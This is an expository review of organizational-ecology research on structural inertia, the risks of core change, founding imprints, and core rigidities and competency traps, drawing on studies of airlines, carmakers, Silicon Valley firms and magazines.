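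Yang and Aldrich give more weight to internal work. In their sample, few starting conditions lowered the risk of failure, while founders' later efforts to raise money, establish routines and gain public recognition mattered much more. This held even after they took financial performance into account. They studied founders creating their first routines, for instance by drafting a plan or hiring an accountant, whereas Singh and colleagues studied changes in existing organizations. It may be dangerous to have no routines but not to change them later. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because founders who expect to succeed have more reason to hire an accountant.

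In *How Nonprofits Close*, Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz (2005) collected accounts of 31 closures in Minneapolis–St. Paul from former executives and board members. They argue that a nonprofit is always vulnerable to the opinions of funders, clients and the public, because its results are hard to measure and it exists to benefit the community. It is also vulnerable to its own members' loss of faith, because many of them work there for the mission. But goodwill, donations and volunteers can protect a new nonprofit from the liability of newness.

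In Duckles and colleagues' model of closure, an organization first suffers a failed program, a loss of outside support or a financial crisis, and responds by expanding or contracting. If it expands, it has to learn new routines just when it needs stability. If it contracts, it loses skills and appears to outsiders to be in decline. When the response fails, members lose commitment and leave. A nonprofit can also close because it has achieved its purpose, but a failure rate would count that closure the same way as a bankruptcy. Duckles and colleagues studied only organizations that closed, so we can't tell from their cases how often the same emergency measures succeed.

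Even when a nonprofit closed can be uncertain. Nonprofit Quarterly describes American charities that existed only on paper until the tax authority introduced a reporting requirement they could not meet. A researcher who relied on the tax register would have dated their closure too late.

### Whether small organizations change more easily

Small organizations have fewer people to persuade and fewer units to adjust, so it seems they should find change easier. Hannan and Freeman agreed that small organizations attempt change more often than large ones, but expected them to die in the attempt more often, because they have less to live on while their work is disrupted. We can't deduce whether small organizations complete more changes without knowing the size of each effect.

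Suppose that each year 20 out of 100 small organizations attempt a core change, compared with 5 out of 100 large ones, and that the attempt kills a tenth of the large ones. If 30 percent of the small organizations' attempts are fatal, 14 small organizations complete a change, against an average of 4.5 large ones. If 80 percent are fatal, only 4 small ones do, and a researcher who counted completed changes would conclude that small organizations were slightly more inert, although they had tried four times as often. In both cases, attempted change kills more small organizations than large ones, so part of the apparent liability of smallness could result from trying to change more often.

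Hannan and Freeman made an exception for small organizations that are simply the tools of one leader. Such an organization can change its strategy almost as quickly as its leader has a new idea, since nobody else has the authority or standing to object. Its inertia rises once the leader delegates authority and members develop their own expectations. Until then, adaptation may account for as much of the change in a population of such organizations as selection does.

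But an organization of this kind also depends on its leader's willingness to continue. Many of the start-ups in Yang and Aldrich's sample were probably similar, since more than half had a single owner. Of the founders who quit, only 8 percent reported that anyone else was still working on the business.

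## Whether changing its core endangers an organization

Researchers have studied charities, airlines, savings institutions, newspapers and carmakers to test the claim that core change is dangerous. Organizations that changed their core failed more often afterwards in some of these populations but not in others, and the result often depended on which feature changed. The findings differ partly because a change affects survival through both the upheaval it causes and the new situation it leads to, and these effects can cancel out.

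### Process and content effects

The process effect is the harm done by the act of changing. Haveman, Russo and Meyer (2001), in *Organizational Environments in Flux*, attribute it to moving resources from ordinary work to reorganizing, learning new routines and building relations with new partners. The content effect is the gain or loss from being in the new state. Haveman and colleagues expect the process effect to be negative, while the content effect can be positive or negative, depending on the luck and skill of the people who choose the change and carry it out.

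Structural inertia theory's main prediction is about the process effect, so a study that doesn't separate this from the content effect cannot test the prediction. Suppose that weekly newspapers fail at a rate of 0.10 a year and long-established dailies at 0.06, and that weeklies which switch to daily publication fail at 0.10 in the following year. A researcher who compared the switchers with the remaining weeklies would find no difference and might conclude that switching is harmless. But established dailies fail at 0.06, so the upheaval of switching raises the switchers' failure rate by 0.04, which cancels the benefit of being a daily.

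The same researcher could just as easily make the opposite mistake and, if established dailies and recent switchers both failed at a rate of 0.15, blame the upheaval of switching for harm that came entirely from being a daily. Comparing switchers with organizations already in the new state helps avoid both errors. The comparison isn't perfect, because the towns with established dailies may always have been richer.

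Even experts find content effects hard to foresee. When the American telephone company AT&T split up in the 1980s, it kept its long-distance, equipment and research businesses, while seven new regional companies took over local service. Haveman and colleagues recount that two prominent participants in the case wrote in 1983 that AT&T had clearly won. About 18 months later, they wrote that the regional companies would do better. They explained that state regulators had unexpectedly blocked increases in local rates, which forced AT&T to hand over some of its long-distance revenue.

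### What happened to organizations that changed

Most tests use event-history analysis. Researchers record when each organization in a population opened, changed and closed, then estimate how much a change raises or lowers the failure rate, allowing for differences in age, size and outside conditions.

Singh, House and Tucker ran the first such test in 1986 on voluntary social service organizations in Toronto. Organizations that changed their service area or sponsor were more likely to fail, but those that changed their goals or structure were not. The result for goals counts against the theory, since Hannan and Freeman ranked stated goals first among core features. This may be because a charity can reword its goals without doing anything differently. An organization that changes its sponsor or service area has to win over new backers or clients, so those results fit the view that change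 is dangerous mainly when it unsettles outsiders.

Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985, during which 62 failed. They recorded a core change when an airline switched between carrying one kind of load, such as passengers, and carrying several, or when it bought other businesses to diversify or sold them off. None of these changes had a significant effect on the failure rate.

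This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The airlines made only 89 such changes, so the study could easily have missed a substantial effect. Many of the changes may also have been minor, since the average airline earned 91 percent of its revenue from its largest product. And because Kelly and Amburgey used the total number of changes an airline had made to date, a change from last month counted as much as one from ten years earlier. If the harm fades with time, this method will understate it.

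Californian savings and loan associations had mostly lent money for homes. Federal laws of 1980 and 1982 opened other markets to federally chartered associations, and a state law of January 1983 allowed associations to put up to 45 percent of their assets into consumer loans. In a 1990 version of Heather Haveman's study of what followed, which Kelly and Amburgey cite, three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five had no effect.

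Haveman and colleagues cite the version published in 1992 for the point that core change is more likely to help an organization after a sudden shock to its industry. Keeping the same core is also dangerous then, so the content effect is more often positive. But the process effect may be as large as ever, since a lender that has only made mortgages still has to learn how to judge a car loan.

The clearest evidence that the process of changing is itself harmful comes from 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A newspaper's risk of failure jumped right after a change and then declined, although the effect also depended on the newspaper's stage of life. We would expect this decline if the harm came from temporary upheaval, since a move into a worse market would keep the risk high. But some of the decline could also occur because the weakest newspapers fail first, leaving stronger ones behind.

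In *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, Dobrev, Kim and Carroll mention several other studies in which the risk did not decline over time, including Minkoff's 1999 study of advocacy organizations. They suggest that some of these organizations were harmed by ending up in the wrong position as well as by the change itself. Advocacy organizations resemble mission-built research organizations more closely than newspapers or airlines do, because both depend on a cause and on supporters who share it. An organization that changes its cause may lose some of those supporters for good.

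Dobrev and colleagues studied 2,197 American carmakers from 1885 to 1981. They defined a firm's position by the range of horsepower across its models, and recorded a change whenever the midpoint of that range moved from one year to the next. On average across all firms, such a change had no significant effect on failure.

The result differed when the analysis let the effect of change vary with a firm's size and the range of engine power across its cars. Change then raised the failure rate of firms making between six and about a million cars a year. The effect was greatest at about 2,600 cars a year, where a change multiplied the failure rate of a firm with a very narrow range by about 1.7. A range of 67 horsepower was enough to cancel this increase, perhaps because firms that already made many kinds of car had practice moving people and money between them.

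Firms that made five cars a year or fewer seem to have gained from changing, which contradicts Hannan and Freeman's expectation that small organizations are more likely to die when they try to change. But many of the smallest makers built cars to order in a garage or shop, so they may have had few routines to disrupt. They were perhaps closer to the organizations that Hannan and Freeman treated as an exception, those that are simply the tools of one leader.

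### One change makes another more likely

Organizations that have made one kind of change are often more likely to make it again, a pattern Kelly and Amburgey call momentum. Among the Finnish newspapers, the chance of another change of the same kind rose immediately after a change and then declined. Among the airlines, all four kinds of change were more likely after an earlier change of the same kind, and generally less likely after changes of other kinds.

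Carmakers showed the same tendency. Dobrev and colleagues estimate that a firm that had already changed position 17 times was about twice as likely to change again as one that had never changed. All firms changed less in years when the market's center, defined by the four largest firms, stayed where it was. In those years, though, the experienced firm was more than four times as likely to change as the inexperienced one. Dobrev and colleagues think success with past changes leads firms to misread a stable market and change when they don't need to.

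Organizations may also differ in how likely they are to change. Suppose half the organizations in a population have a 5 percent chance of changing each year and the other half a 20 percent chance, and that past changes have no influence on later ones. In an average year 12.5 percent of organizations change, but of those that changed last year, 17 percent change again, because most of them belong to the 20 percent group. This difference could also produce the later decline, since the longer an organization goes without another change, the more likely it is to belong to the 5 percent group.

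Part of the momentum may also come simply from airlines that kept adding and dropping a sideline, because an airline that has gone from one product to several cannot do so again until it has gone back to one.

If momentum is real, an organization can change often and still be inert. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that inertia is high when organizations keep extending past trends while their environment changes. By that standard, Firestone was inert despite its activity.

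### Whether older organizations change less

Hannan and Freeman expected core change to become less likely as organizations age. In 1988, Singh, Tucker and Meinhard tested this with data from 1970 to 1982 on 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto. At first, every kind of change appeared to become more frequent with age, which is the result Kelly and Amburgey report. But Singh and Lumsden explain that when the researchers allowed for the time since each organization's last change, changes to core features such as the sponsor became less frequent with age, while changes to peripheral features such as the chief executive became more frequent.

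This correction matters because organizations become more likely to change the longer they have gone without changing, and only old organizations can have gone long without changing. Suppose every charity reviews its sponsor once every ten years. Three-year-old charities will almost never change sponsors and ten-year-old ones often will, even if age itself doesn't affect how flexible they are.

Singh and Lumsden found the other evidence mixed. Older airlines and older business magazines changed less. After a radical change in their industry, older health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care to members for a fixed fee, took longer than younger ones to convert from nonprofit to for-profit. Strategic change in day care centers peaked twice, once in adolescence and again later in life.

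Singh and Lumsden also count a study of semiconductor companies as evidence that older organizations are more fluid, because the companies' strategies moved further from the original ones as they aged. However, this distance is weak evidence of how fast the companies were changing, since a company that changes a little less each year still ends up further from where it began.

### Why the results are uncertain

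Troubled organizations tend to try something new, which can make change look more dangerous than it is. The opposite bias is also possible, because changing costs money. In a 1990 study of 756 Toronto day care centers, Baum found that centers were less likely to change their core when capital became more expensive for small businesses. If only organizations with money to spare can change, change will look safer than it is.

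Dobrev and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by estimating each carmaker's chance of changing and including the estimate in a second analysis of failure. Change still became more harmful as firms grew, at least up to a point, but the apparent benefit of having changed before was no longer statistically significant. The check could correct only for differences they had measured, such as size and market position, and they had not measured profits.

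The records can also miss failed attempts at change. A charity that closes while negotiating with a new sponsor may appear in the data as one that never changed sponsors. If this happens often, studies of completed changes will underestimate the danger of attempting one.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs to the core. Kelly and Amburgey list structure among the core features of the Toronto organizations, while Singh and Lumsden call it peripheral. Some researchers have treated a new chief executive as a peripheral change, yet Dobrev counted a new editor-in-chief at a newspaper as a core one. *Cosmetic, Speculative, and Adaptive Organizational-Change in the Wine Industry* (Delacroix and Swaminathan, 1991) tracked Californian wineries from 1946 to 1984 and measured two forms of diversification, along with purchases and sales of land. Land may be central to a winery that grows its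 own grapes but incidental to one that buys them. *Relationship between Organizational Change and Failure in the Wine Industry* (Stoeberl, Parker and Joo, 1998) used the same design for Missouri wineries so that the two states could be compared. It is hard to see how one design could be used to compare wineries with charities.

Like Hannan and colleagues, Dobrev and colleagues would judge whether a change is core by how many further changes it forces. This test would work across industries, but researchers would have to count the further changes without knowing which organizations failed. Otherwise they might label a change as core because it proved fatal, which would make the theory impossible to disprove.

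Closure is an imperfect measure of failure. Kelly and Amburgey counted acquired airlines as failures, though excluding them did not affect the results. Dobrev and colleagues did not count mergers and acquisitions as failures, but did count carmakers that left for another industry. A carmaker that switched to tractors and prospered would therefore count as a failure, even though it had changed its core and survived. Closure also doesn't measure decline in organizations that survive. Haveman and colleagues looked at the financial performance of hospitals and savings associations, but many nonprofits have no comparable measure of performance.

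### Rare, slow or dangerous

The claim that organizations seldom change their core is plausible, but the evidence for it depends heavily on what researchers count as a core change. The 136 airlines made 89 changes in 23 years, while carmakers moved the midpoint of their horsepower range in about half of the yearly records. A firm can hardly become a different kind of organization every other year, so many of the carmakers' changes were probably routine updates to their models.

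The claim that organizations change too slowly is the least tested. Kelly and Amburgey studied a single event, the airline deregulation of 1978, so they did not have to measure how fast the environment was changing. Afterwards, airlines became less likely to diversify or to sell off subsidiaries, and no more likely to change what they carried. Kelly and Amburgey had predicted from inertia theory that core change would increase, so they took this as evidence against the theory. But one would also expect inert organizations not to respond to an upheaval. The airlines may also have responded in ways the study did not measure, such as reorganizing their routes around hubs.

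Organizations in other populations did respond to changes in their environment. The Toronto voluntary organizations changed their core features more often during two periods of new legislation, and carmakers were about twice as likely to change position in years when the center of the market moved. These findings don't show whether organizations respond fast enough.

The evidence on whether core change endangers organizations is better, and it supports a narrower claim than Hannan and Freeman's. Dobrev and colleagues judged that most studies had found higher failure rates after core change. But the results of individual studies suggest that some core changes, such as losing a sponsor or moving to a new service area, are dangerous, while others have no measurable effect.

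Changing its core may also be less dangerous for an organization than becoming new again. With the invented numbers used earlier, a full reset would multiply a six-year-old organization's failure rate by nearly five. The largest increase among carmakers was a factor of about 1.7, which would be more like making that organization three years old again. But if many of the carmakers' changes were only new models, a real change of core could raise the failure rate considerably more.

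## How founding conditions persist

Structural inertia explains why organizations keep their core features, but not how they got them. Many of these features date from the organization's first years. A founding imprint is a feature that an organization acquires when it is new and keeps after the conditions that produced it have gone.

### What makes a feature an imprint

Stinchcombe argued in a 1965 essay that organizations founded in the same period resemble one another long afterwards. Most American college fraternities, for example, date from one of three waves. The first came in the 1840s, as liberal arts colleges in the North became more secular, and the second came in the South in the late 1860s. The third came between 1900 and 1920, when Black, Catholic and Jewish students founded fraternities that opposed discrimination. Fraternities from each wave kept features of the period when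 they were founded, even as American colleges changed.

Later researchers called this imprinting. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined it by three elements: a short period in which an organization is unusually open to influence, features acquired in that period that reflect the environment at the time, and the persistence of those features after the environment has changed considerably. *Survival beyond succession?* (Haveman and Khaire, 2004) gives the example of Israel's kibbutzim, collective settlements founded by socialist Zionists. The founders wanted the kibbutzim to be self-sufficient, so the settlements banned hired labor for many years.

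Imprinting is a more specific claim than inertia. Inertia means only that an organization changes slowly, whatever it is like. If its founding also left an imprint, we can guess some of its features from when it was founded. A museum founded in 1890, for example, will probably still have rows of glass cases, while one founded in 1990 will probably have interactive displays.

In path dependence, by contrast, an early event, often an accident, matters more and more because later steps reinforce it. If an early visitor left the 1890 museum a collection of clocks, other collectors might add theirs until it became a clock museum. Nobody could have predicted that from the conditions of 1890. Path dependence therefore allows organizations that started out alike to become different, whereas imprinting implies that organizations of the same age will be alike.

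### How founding choices outlast the founding

Early employees help choose later ones, and they tend to choose people who suit the organization as they know it, so how long they stay affects how long founding conditions persist. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, calculate that a firm losing 13 percent of its staff a year, the average among the young Silicon Valley firms they studied, would still have 43 percent of its original employees after six years. If it lost 26 percent a year, 16 percent would remain.

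Early routines also become standards. One founder in the same study wrote an employee handbook as her first task as chief executive. She introduced written performance evaluations in the first year and planned to hire a full-time personnel specialist when the company reached 50 employees. Anyone who later wanted a looser company would have had to abolish these rules, which takes more effort than never introducing them.

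In *Strategic Change: The Effects of Founding and History*, a study of semiconductor firms, Boeker (1989) found that the circumstances of founding shaped a firm's first strategy by helping to build agreement on it within the firm. Conditions after founding also affected how far the strategy persisted. Another 1989 article by Boeker, on the same industry between 1958 and 1985, examines how departments gain power. Founding strategy and departmental power are probably connected, since a department that gains money and influence from the first strategy has a reason to defend it.

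Founders who stay in charge can protect their own choices. Among Baron and colleagues' firms, 57 percent of those still led by a founder had kept the founder's approach to employment in full, compared with 23 percent of those led by someone else. But long tenure doesn't always preserve the original plan. In a later article also titled *Strategic change*, Boeker (1997) found that firms changed strategy more when their chief executives and top teams had long tenures. Perhaps secure leaders can overturn their own decisions more easily than newcomers can.

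### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

Baron and colleagues' data came from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron and Michael Hannan began in 1994. The project covered Silicon Valley firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. The firms had at least 10 employees. The typical firm was six years old, and nearly all were about ten or younger.

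Researchers asked a founder of each firm which organizational model he or she had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. They classified the answers by what tied employees to the firm, how the firm selected them and how it controlled their work. Five combinations were both common and coherent. The counts in the table come from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006).

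| Employment model | What ties employees to the firm | Basis for hiring | Control of work | Firms founded on it | Firms still using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
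| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the role | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| Other combinations | Varies | Varies | Varies | 70 | 48 |

In 94 of the 156 firms, the founder and the current chief executive gave answers in the same row of the table. If their answers had been unrelated, about 46 would have matched. But the table may overstate persistence, because often the same person answered both questions, and because some firms moved from one unusual combination to another, which the table does not show as a change. When the researchers counted those moves, about half of the firms had changed their model in about six years, which is a lot for a feature that founders are supposed to have imprinted.

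The number of managers and administrators the firms employed provides better evidence of an imprint. According to Baron and colleagues, an earlier study from the project found that the founder's original model predicted this number, while the current chief executive's model did not. The result also eases the worry that founders adjusted their memories to fit what the firm had become, since in that case the current chief executive's answers should have been the better predictor.

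The engineering model may look more common than it was, because the researchers used it as the default when an answer was unclear.

### What happened when firms changed their employment model

Baron and colleagues compared employee turnover at 101 firms between 1991 and 1995 and found that the more a firm's model had changed, the more employees left. Their simplest analysis implies turnover of about 7 percent a year at a firm that kept its founder's model and about 21 percent at one that changed all three parts of it. They mistakenly report the gap as only 3.9 percentage points. They analyzed the square roots of turnover rates, and to convert back they squared the difference between the two roots instead of squaring each root and then subtracting. The effect was nearly as strong after they allowed for each firm's size, age and changes of chief executive.

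Turnover also depended on which model a firm left and which it adopted. It was especially high at firms that abandoned the commitment or star model for an unusual combination, and moving to bureaucracy or autocracy generally raised it too. However, some of these comparisons rest on very few firms. Only one firm with turnover data went from star to bureaucracy, and only one from bureaucracy to engineering.

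Long-serving employees seem to have been the most likely to leave when a firm changed its model, perhaps because they had joined on terms that no longer applied. Firms that had changed their model had fewer employees with at least five years' service and more with six months or less, even after Baron and colleagues allowed for overall turnover. A change also seems to have caused more departures when the first chief executive was still in charge. Baron and colleagues suggest that a founder who breaks an understanding with employees and then stays is a constant reminder of the breach.

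Among the 54 firms with enough financial data, those with higher turnover grew their revenue more slowly. Changing models had no clear effect on revenue beyond its effect on turnover.

Baron and colleagues could not date the changes in firms' models, so high turnover might have caused the changes rather than resulted from them. Hannan, Baron and colleagues reduced this problem by recording each firm's model first and then following the firm until June 2001. They counted a firm as failed if it disbanded, disappeared, or sold itself in what the press and analysts described as a failure. This is a better measure than the airline study's, which counted every acquisition as a failure.

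Of the 154 firms in the study, 28 failed. Firms that had changed their employment model failed at about three times the rate of those that had not, whether or not they had also hired a chief executive from outside. Hiring an outsider without changing the model had no detectable effect on failure. The largest increase among carmakers was much smaller, a factor of about 1.7, perhaps because a firm's terms with its employees are closer to its core than the range of engines it sells.

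None of the firms founded on the commitment model failed, but there were only about 11 of them. At the sample's average risk of failure, a group that small would have roughly a one in nine chance of having no failures.

The researchers also expected firms that changed their model to be less likely to go public, but found no clear effect. Among the 42 firms that did go public during the study, those that had changed their model without hiring an outsider grew in market value by about 5 percent less each month. The researchers calculated that, after three years, a firm with a stable model would be worth 5.8 times as much as one that had changed. Their full equation implies a ratio closer to 3.6, because differences in value fade slightly each month. Both ratios are large enough to warrant caution, since the sample was 42 firms and the period included the dot-com boom and crash.

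Money trouble could explain part of the higher failure rate. Hannan told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2007) that firms often change how they manage employees to cut costs, and the school's article adds that investors sometimes pressed for tighter control when money was short. A cash shortage may therefore lead a firm to change its model and also cause it to fail. The analysis of failure controlled for revenue and venture funding, but not for how much cash a firm had left.

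### When the founder leaves

New leaders did little harm in the Stanford sample, and a change of chief executive lowered the death rate among Toronto's voluntary organizations. Haveman and Khaire suspected that a founder's departure is more dangerous when the organization exists to promote the founder's beliefs, because a successor with the same zeal is hard to find.

They tested this on 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860. To measure ideology, they counted words that expressed commitment to a cause in the opening statements of purpose of 120 magazines. They then gave each type of magazine a single rating. Religious and social reform magazines were rated strongly ideological, political, women's and children's magazines were in the middle, and literary, scientific, medical, agricultural and general magazines were rated weakly ideological.

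Losing a founding editor raised a magazine's failure rate by about 70 percent on average. Losing a founding publisher, who handled finances and printing, had no statistically significant effect. This difference suggests that the harm came from losing the person who decided what the magazine stood for.

Strongly ideological magazines generally lasted longer than others, but losing their founding editor hurt them more. Haveman and Khaire estimate that the departure multiplied the failure rate by a factor about 2.3 times as large at a strongly ideological magazine as at a weakly ideological one. A label in their results reverses the ideology scale, which would also reverse this finding. The label is probably wrong, since magazines with high scores were more likely to have ties to a church, college or learned society, as one would expect of religious magazines.

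Such ties lowered the failure rate, and there was weak evidence that they reduced the harm from losing a founding editor at strongly ideological magazines. A church that sponsors a magazine, for example, can look for another believer to edit it. But editors may have left because their magazines were already failing, and Haveman and Khaire had too little circulation data to check this.

Founders sometimes leave so early that their continued control can't explain why an organization's early features last. In *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) observed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The researchers treat the venture's imprint as having built up in layers and kept developing after the founding, which is in some tension with the idea of one short sensitive period.

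A founder's relatives may act differently than the founder would have. Ahrens and colleagues (2025) found in *Crisis reveals character* that founders and founding families had different effects on how companies in crisis tried to recover and how well they did. These effects varied with the severity of the crisis and the age of the company.

### Whether the original choice still fits

Founding choices may last because they were good. Of the Stanford firms in medical technology and research, 42 percent began with the star model, compared with less than 2 percent of the other firms. Many of their founders and leading scientists came from universities and may have copied what they knew. But giving talented scientists a lot of freedom may also be a good way to run a research firm, in which case we don't need an imprint to explain why some of these firms kept doing it.

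Researchers can try to tell the two explanations apart by comparing old and new organizations that face the same conditions today. Suppose 80 percent of the clinics founded in 1980 opened with their own laboratory, but only 20 percent of new clinics do. If clinics keep only what suits them now, the share among the older ones should have fallen toward 20 percent, whereas a founding imprint should have kept it near 80 percent. The two groups would need to have similar patients, and researchers would have to check that clinics without laboratories had not closed more often. Even then, a high share might not reflect an imprint, because an old clinic might sensibly keep a laboratory that it has already paid for but would not build today.

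*The nature, sources, and consequences of firm differences in the early history* compares four early semiconductor makers: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. It traces their very different results to their technological goals and their ability to link research with manufacturing, which it attributes to the firms' origins and to limits on their ability to change. If all four had kept their original approach because it still worked, their results should have been more alike. But this is a comparison of only four firms, and they may have been suited to different parts of the market.

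The Stanford results seem to count against the idea that firms keep a model because it fits. If that were so, the firms that changed would mostly be those whose model had stopped working, and changing should have helped them. Hannan, Baron and colleagues looked for particular changes that improved performance and found only one robust case, where leaving the star model seemed to make a public share offering more likely. But if investors pushed firms to abandon models that still suited them, changing would have done harm even if founding had left no imprint.

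Founder departures unrelated to performance would provide better evidence. A founder's sudden death comes close, because it ends the founder's control without changing what clients or investors want. If the founder's choices then disappear, that control had probably preserved them. If they survive, they may still suit what clients or investors want, or the early employees and routines may be keeping them in place. Haveman and Khaire counted every kind of departure together, so their data on magazines can't distinguish between these explanations.

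## How core capabilities become core rigidities

A founding choice that still suits most of an organization's work can hinder one new project. In the 1992 article that introduced core rigidities, Leonard-Barton defined a core capability as the knowledge that sets a company apart and gives it an advantage over competitors. A core capability can become a rigidity when the company takes on work that the capability doesn't suit, even if the capability hasn't gotten worse or gone out of date.

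### The four dimensions of a core capability

Leonard-Barton divided a core capability into four linked dimensions. Skills are what employees know how to do. Technical systems are the machines, software and databases that hold knowledge people have built up over the years. Managerial systems are a company's ways of creating and controlling knowledge, such as training, bonuses and career paths. Values determine which kinds of knowledge people respect and whom they trust to make decisions. AcaWiki's *Core capabilities and core rigidities* presents values as Leonard-Barton's addition to the other three.

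An imaginary atlas publisher has skilled cartographers, a database of carefully checked maps, bonuses for accuracy, and a shared belief that a printed error is a disgrace. All four help it produce a new atlas of Africa. The publisher then decides to make a phone app that shows traffic jams. Drivers prefer a rough answer now to an exact one tomorrow. The cartographers are as skilled as before, but the database accepts only checked entries, the bonuses reward whoever finds the last error, and the most respected people in the company think the app is shoddy.

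Leonard-Barton thought technical systems were the easiest dimension to change, because they often belong to a single department. Managerial systems reach across departments, so more people have to accept a change. Skills take longer still, because people build them over years and cannot write all of them down. Values are the hardest, because they are closest to a company's culture. The publisher could replace its database within a year, but its cartographers might never respect a map with mistakes in it. Hannan and Freeman likewise thought an organization's purposes were harder to change than its technology.

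MIT Sloan Management Review's *Shifting Cultural Gears in Technology-Driven Industries* goes further, arguing that attempts to change a company's competencies through strategy, structure, processes or rewards almost always fail if its culture stays the same. This claim is hard to disprove because culture is difficult to measure. If a reform fails, anyone can say that the culture did not change, and if it succeeds, that it did.

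An organization's entrenched values can also favor change. *The Factory as a Learning Laboratory*, Leonard-Barton's MIT Sloan Management Review article, uses the Texan company Chaparral Steel as a model of a factory that judges every activity partly by what it adds to knowledge. If such values persist, they should help the factory keep changing its technology.

### Twenty development projects

Leonard-Barton drew her evidence from case studies of 20 projects at five companies: Ford, Chaparral, Hewlett-Packard (HP), and two she did not name, one in electronics and one in chemicals. Some projects developed products, such as a car or a printer, and others developed production processes. The projects differed in how well they fitted what their company already did best.

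At the electronics company, a capability helped even with unfamiliar work. The company was developing a disk storage system that used thin-film disks. It had traditionally used ferrite-based disks, so its engineers had little or no experience with thin film. But they were excellent engineers who expected to solve problems that seemed impossible. Working at several sites, they invented the new film, the heads that read data from it, and the equipment and software to assemble and test the product.

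HP also had excellent engineers, but they were less help with the HP 150, a personal computer from the early 1980s. HP had long made successful instruments through "next-bench" design, in which designers relied on the needs and opinions of the engineer at the next workbench. This worked well for voltmeters because that engineer was a typical customer, but it misled the designers of a personal computer, most of whose buyers were not engineers. HP also lacked people who knew how to design and manufacture personal computers.

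Even Chaparral had trouble with an electric arc saw for trimming steel beams. Its staff were experts in casting steel, but the saw required an understanding of electromagnetic fields in different alloys. This looks more like a missing skill than a rigidity, though Leonard-Barton argues that the two are connected, because a company that gives one discipline the highest status has trouble attracting the best people in others.

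Status also affects how people treat the work they are given. One engineer managing a project regarded that role as secondary to his engineering, because the route to promotion in his company was technical achievement. That belief probably helped the company produce outstanding engineers, but it weakened his management of a project that needed several disciplines to cooperate.

The freedom that companies give to talented staff can have a similar drawback. Another project manager believed that her company had promised not to interfere with how she ran her team. That freedom may have been one reason she worked so hard on one project. When senior management imposed restrictions, she left two months into her next project, and the company lost the person who had conceived a series of products.

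### How projects dealt with a rigidity

Leonard-Barton described four ways managers respond when a project conflicts with a core capability. They can abandon the project, let it slip back into the company's usual way of working, isolate the team from the rest of the company, or try to reorient the capability. Isolation gives the team more freedom but makes it harder for others to learn from its work.

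HP's DeskJet, an inexpensive printer for homes and offices, is a small example of reorientation. Marketing staff showed prototypes to shoppers in malls and returned with 21 changes they considered important. The designers made only five. They then joined the next round of mall studies, heard the same complaints directly from shoppers, and made the other 16 changes.

The designers evidently had the skills to make all 21 changes, so the obstacle was probably that they did not trust marketing staff to tell them what a printer needed. The mall visit got around this distrust but may not have removed it, since the designers could have gone on trusting only what they heard for themselves. A rigidity in values can therefore be easy to work around in one project and still cause trouble in the next. Leonard-Barton later argued in *Wellsprings of Knowledge* that finding opportunities for new products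 depends on "empathic design", which involves watching how customers behave.

A project is harder to rescue when it conflicts with more dimensions of a company's core capabilities. The chemicals company's plan for a "factory of the future" conflicted with all four. The company's technical systems were inadequate, it had no way to develop people with the necessary mix of skills, and the departments sponsoring the project disagreed about what kinds of knowledge mattered. An intervention aimed at a few engineers would not have solved these problems.

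Twenty projects are too few to show which response works best. Managers are also likely to abandon the least promising projects and try to reorient the company for the most promising ones, which would make reorientation look more effective than it is.

### The competency trap

In 1988, Barbara Levitt and James March described a related problem, the competency trap. An organization gets good results with an inferior method, so it keeps practising that method and never gets enough experience with a superior one to make it worth using.

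Suppose a laboratory has fully mastered a method of growing crystals that yields 10 usable crystals per batch. A new method would yield 6 in the first batch and one more in each later batch, up to a maximum of 15. The table compares the two methods if the laboratory switches.

| Batches grown by the new method | Crystals in the latest batch | Total gain or loss compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|
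| 1 | 6 | −4 |
| 4 | 9 | −10 |
| 5 | 10 | −10 |
| 8 | 13 | −4 |
| 9 | 14 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | +5 |
| 20 | 15 | +55 |

A laboratory that always picks the method with the better current yield will never switch, because the old method yields 10 and the new one starts at 6. Trying the new method once does not help, since its next batch would yield only 7. The laboratory has to accept four worse batches in a row before the methods are equal, and it does not recover its losses until the ninth batch.

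The trap gets worse if the laboratory is still improving at the old, inferior method, because it then gives up more output by switching. If a few more batches raise the old method's yield to 12 and it stays there, a switch takes 15 batches to break even instead of nine.

Staying with the old method is sometimes the right choice. If the laboratory has money for only eight batches, switching would leave it with four fewer crystals in total. It also knows the old method's yield from experience, while the figure of 15 for the new one is a forecast.

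March (1991) described the choice more generally, as one between exploitation, which is using and refining what an organization already knows, and exploration, which is searching for new knowledge. Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organization that learns from its results will tend to do more of it, even when more exploration would help it in the long run.

Competency traps and core rigidities both come from being good at something. In a competency trap, an organization has two methods for the same task and rejects the better one because it has had too little practice with it. HP's difficulty with the HP 150 was a core rigidity. The company applied a practised method, asking the engineer on the next bench, to a task that the method did not suit, and more practice would not have helped.

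### New technology, new combinations and old customers

Sometimes a new technology makes a company's skills worthless. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson (1986) called such a change competence-destroying, meaning that the technology requires skills and knowledge that existing producers do not have. When diesel locomotives replaced steam ones, for example, knowing how to build a boiler was of little use in making a diesel engine. In their study of cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers, newcomers usually introduced competence-destroying technology, while established firms usually introduced technology that built on existing skills. A core rigidity, by contrast, can exist while the skill is still valuable, as next-bench design was for HP's instruments even after it had not worked for the HP 150.

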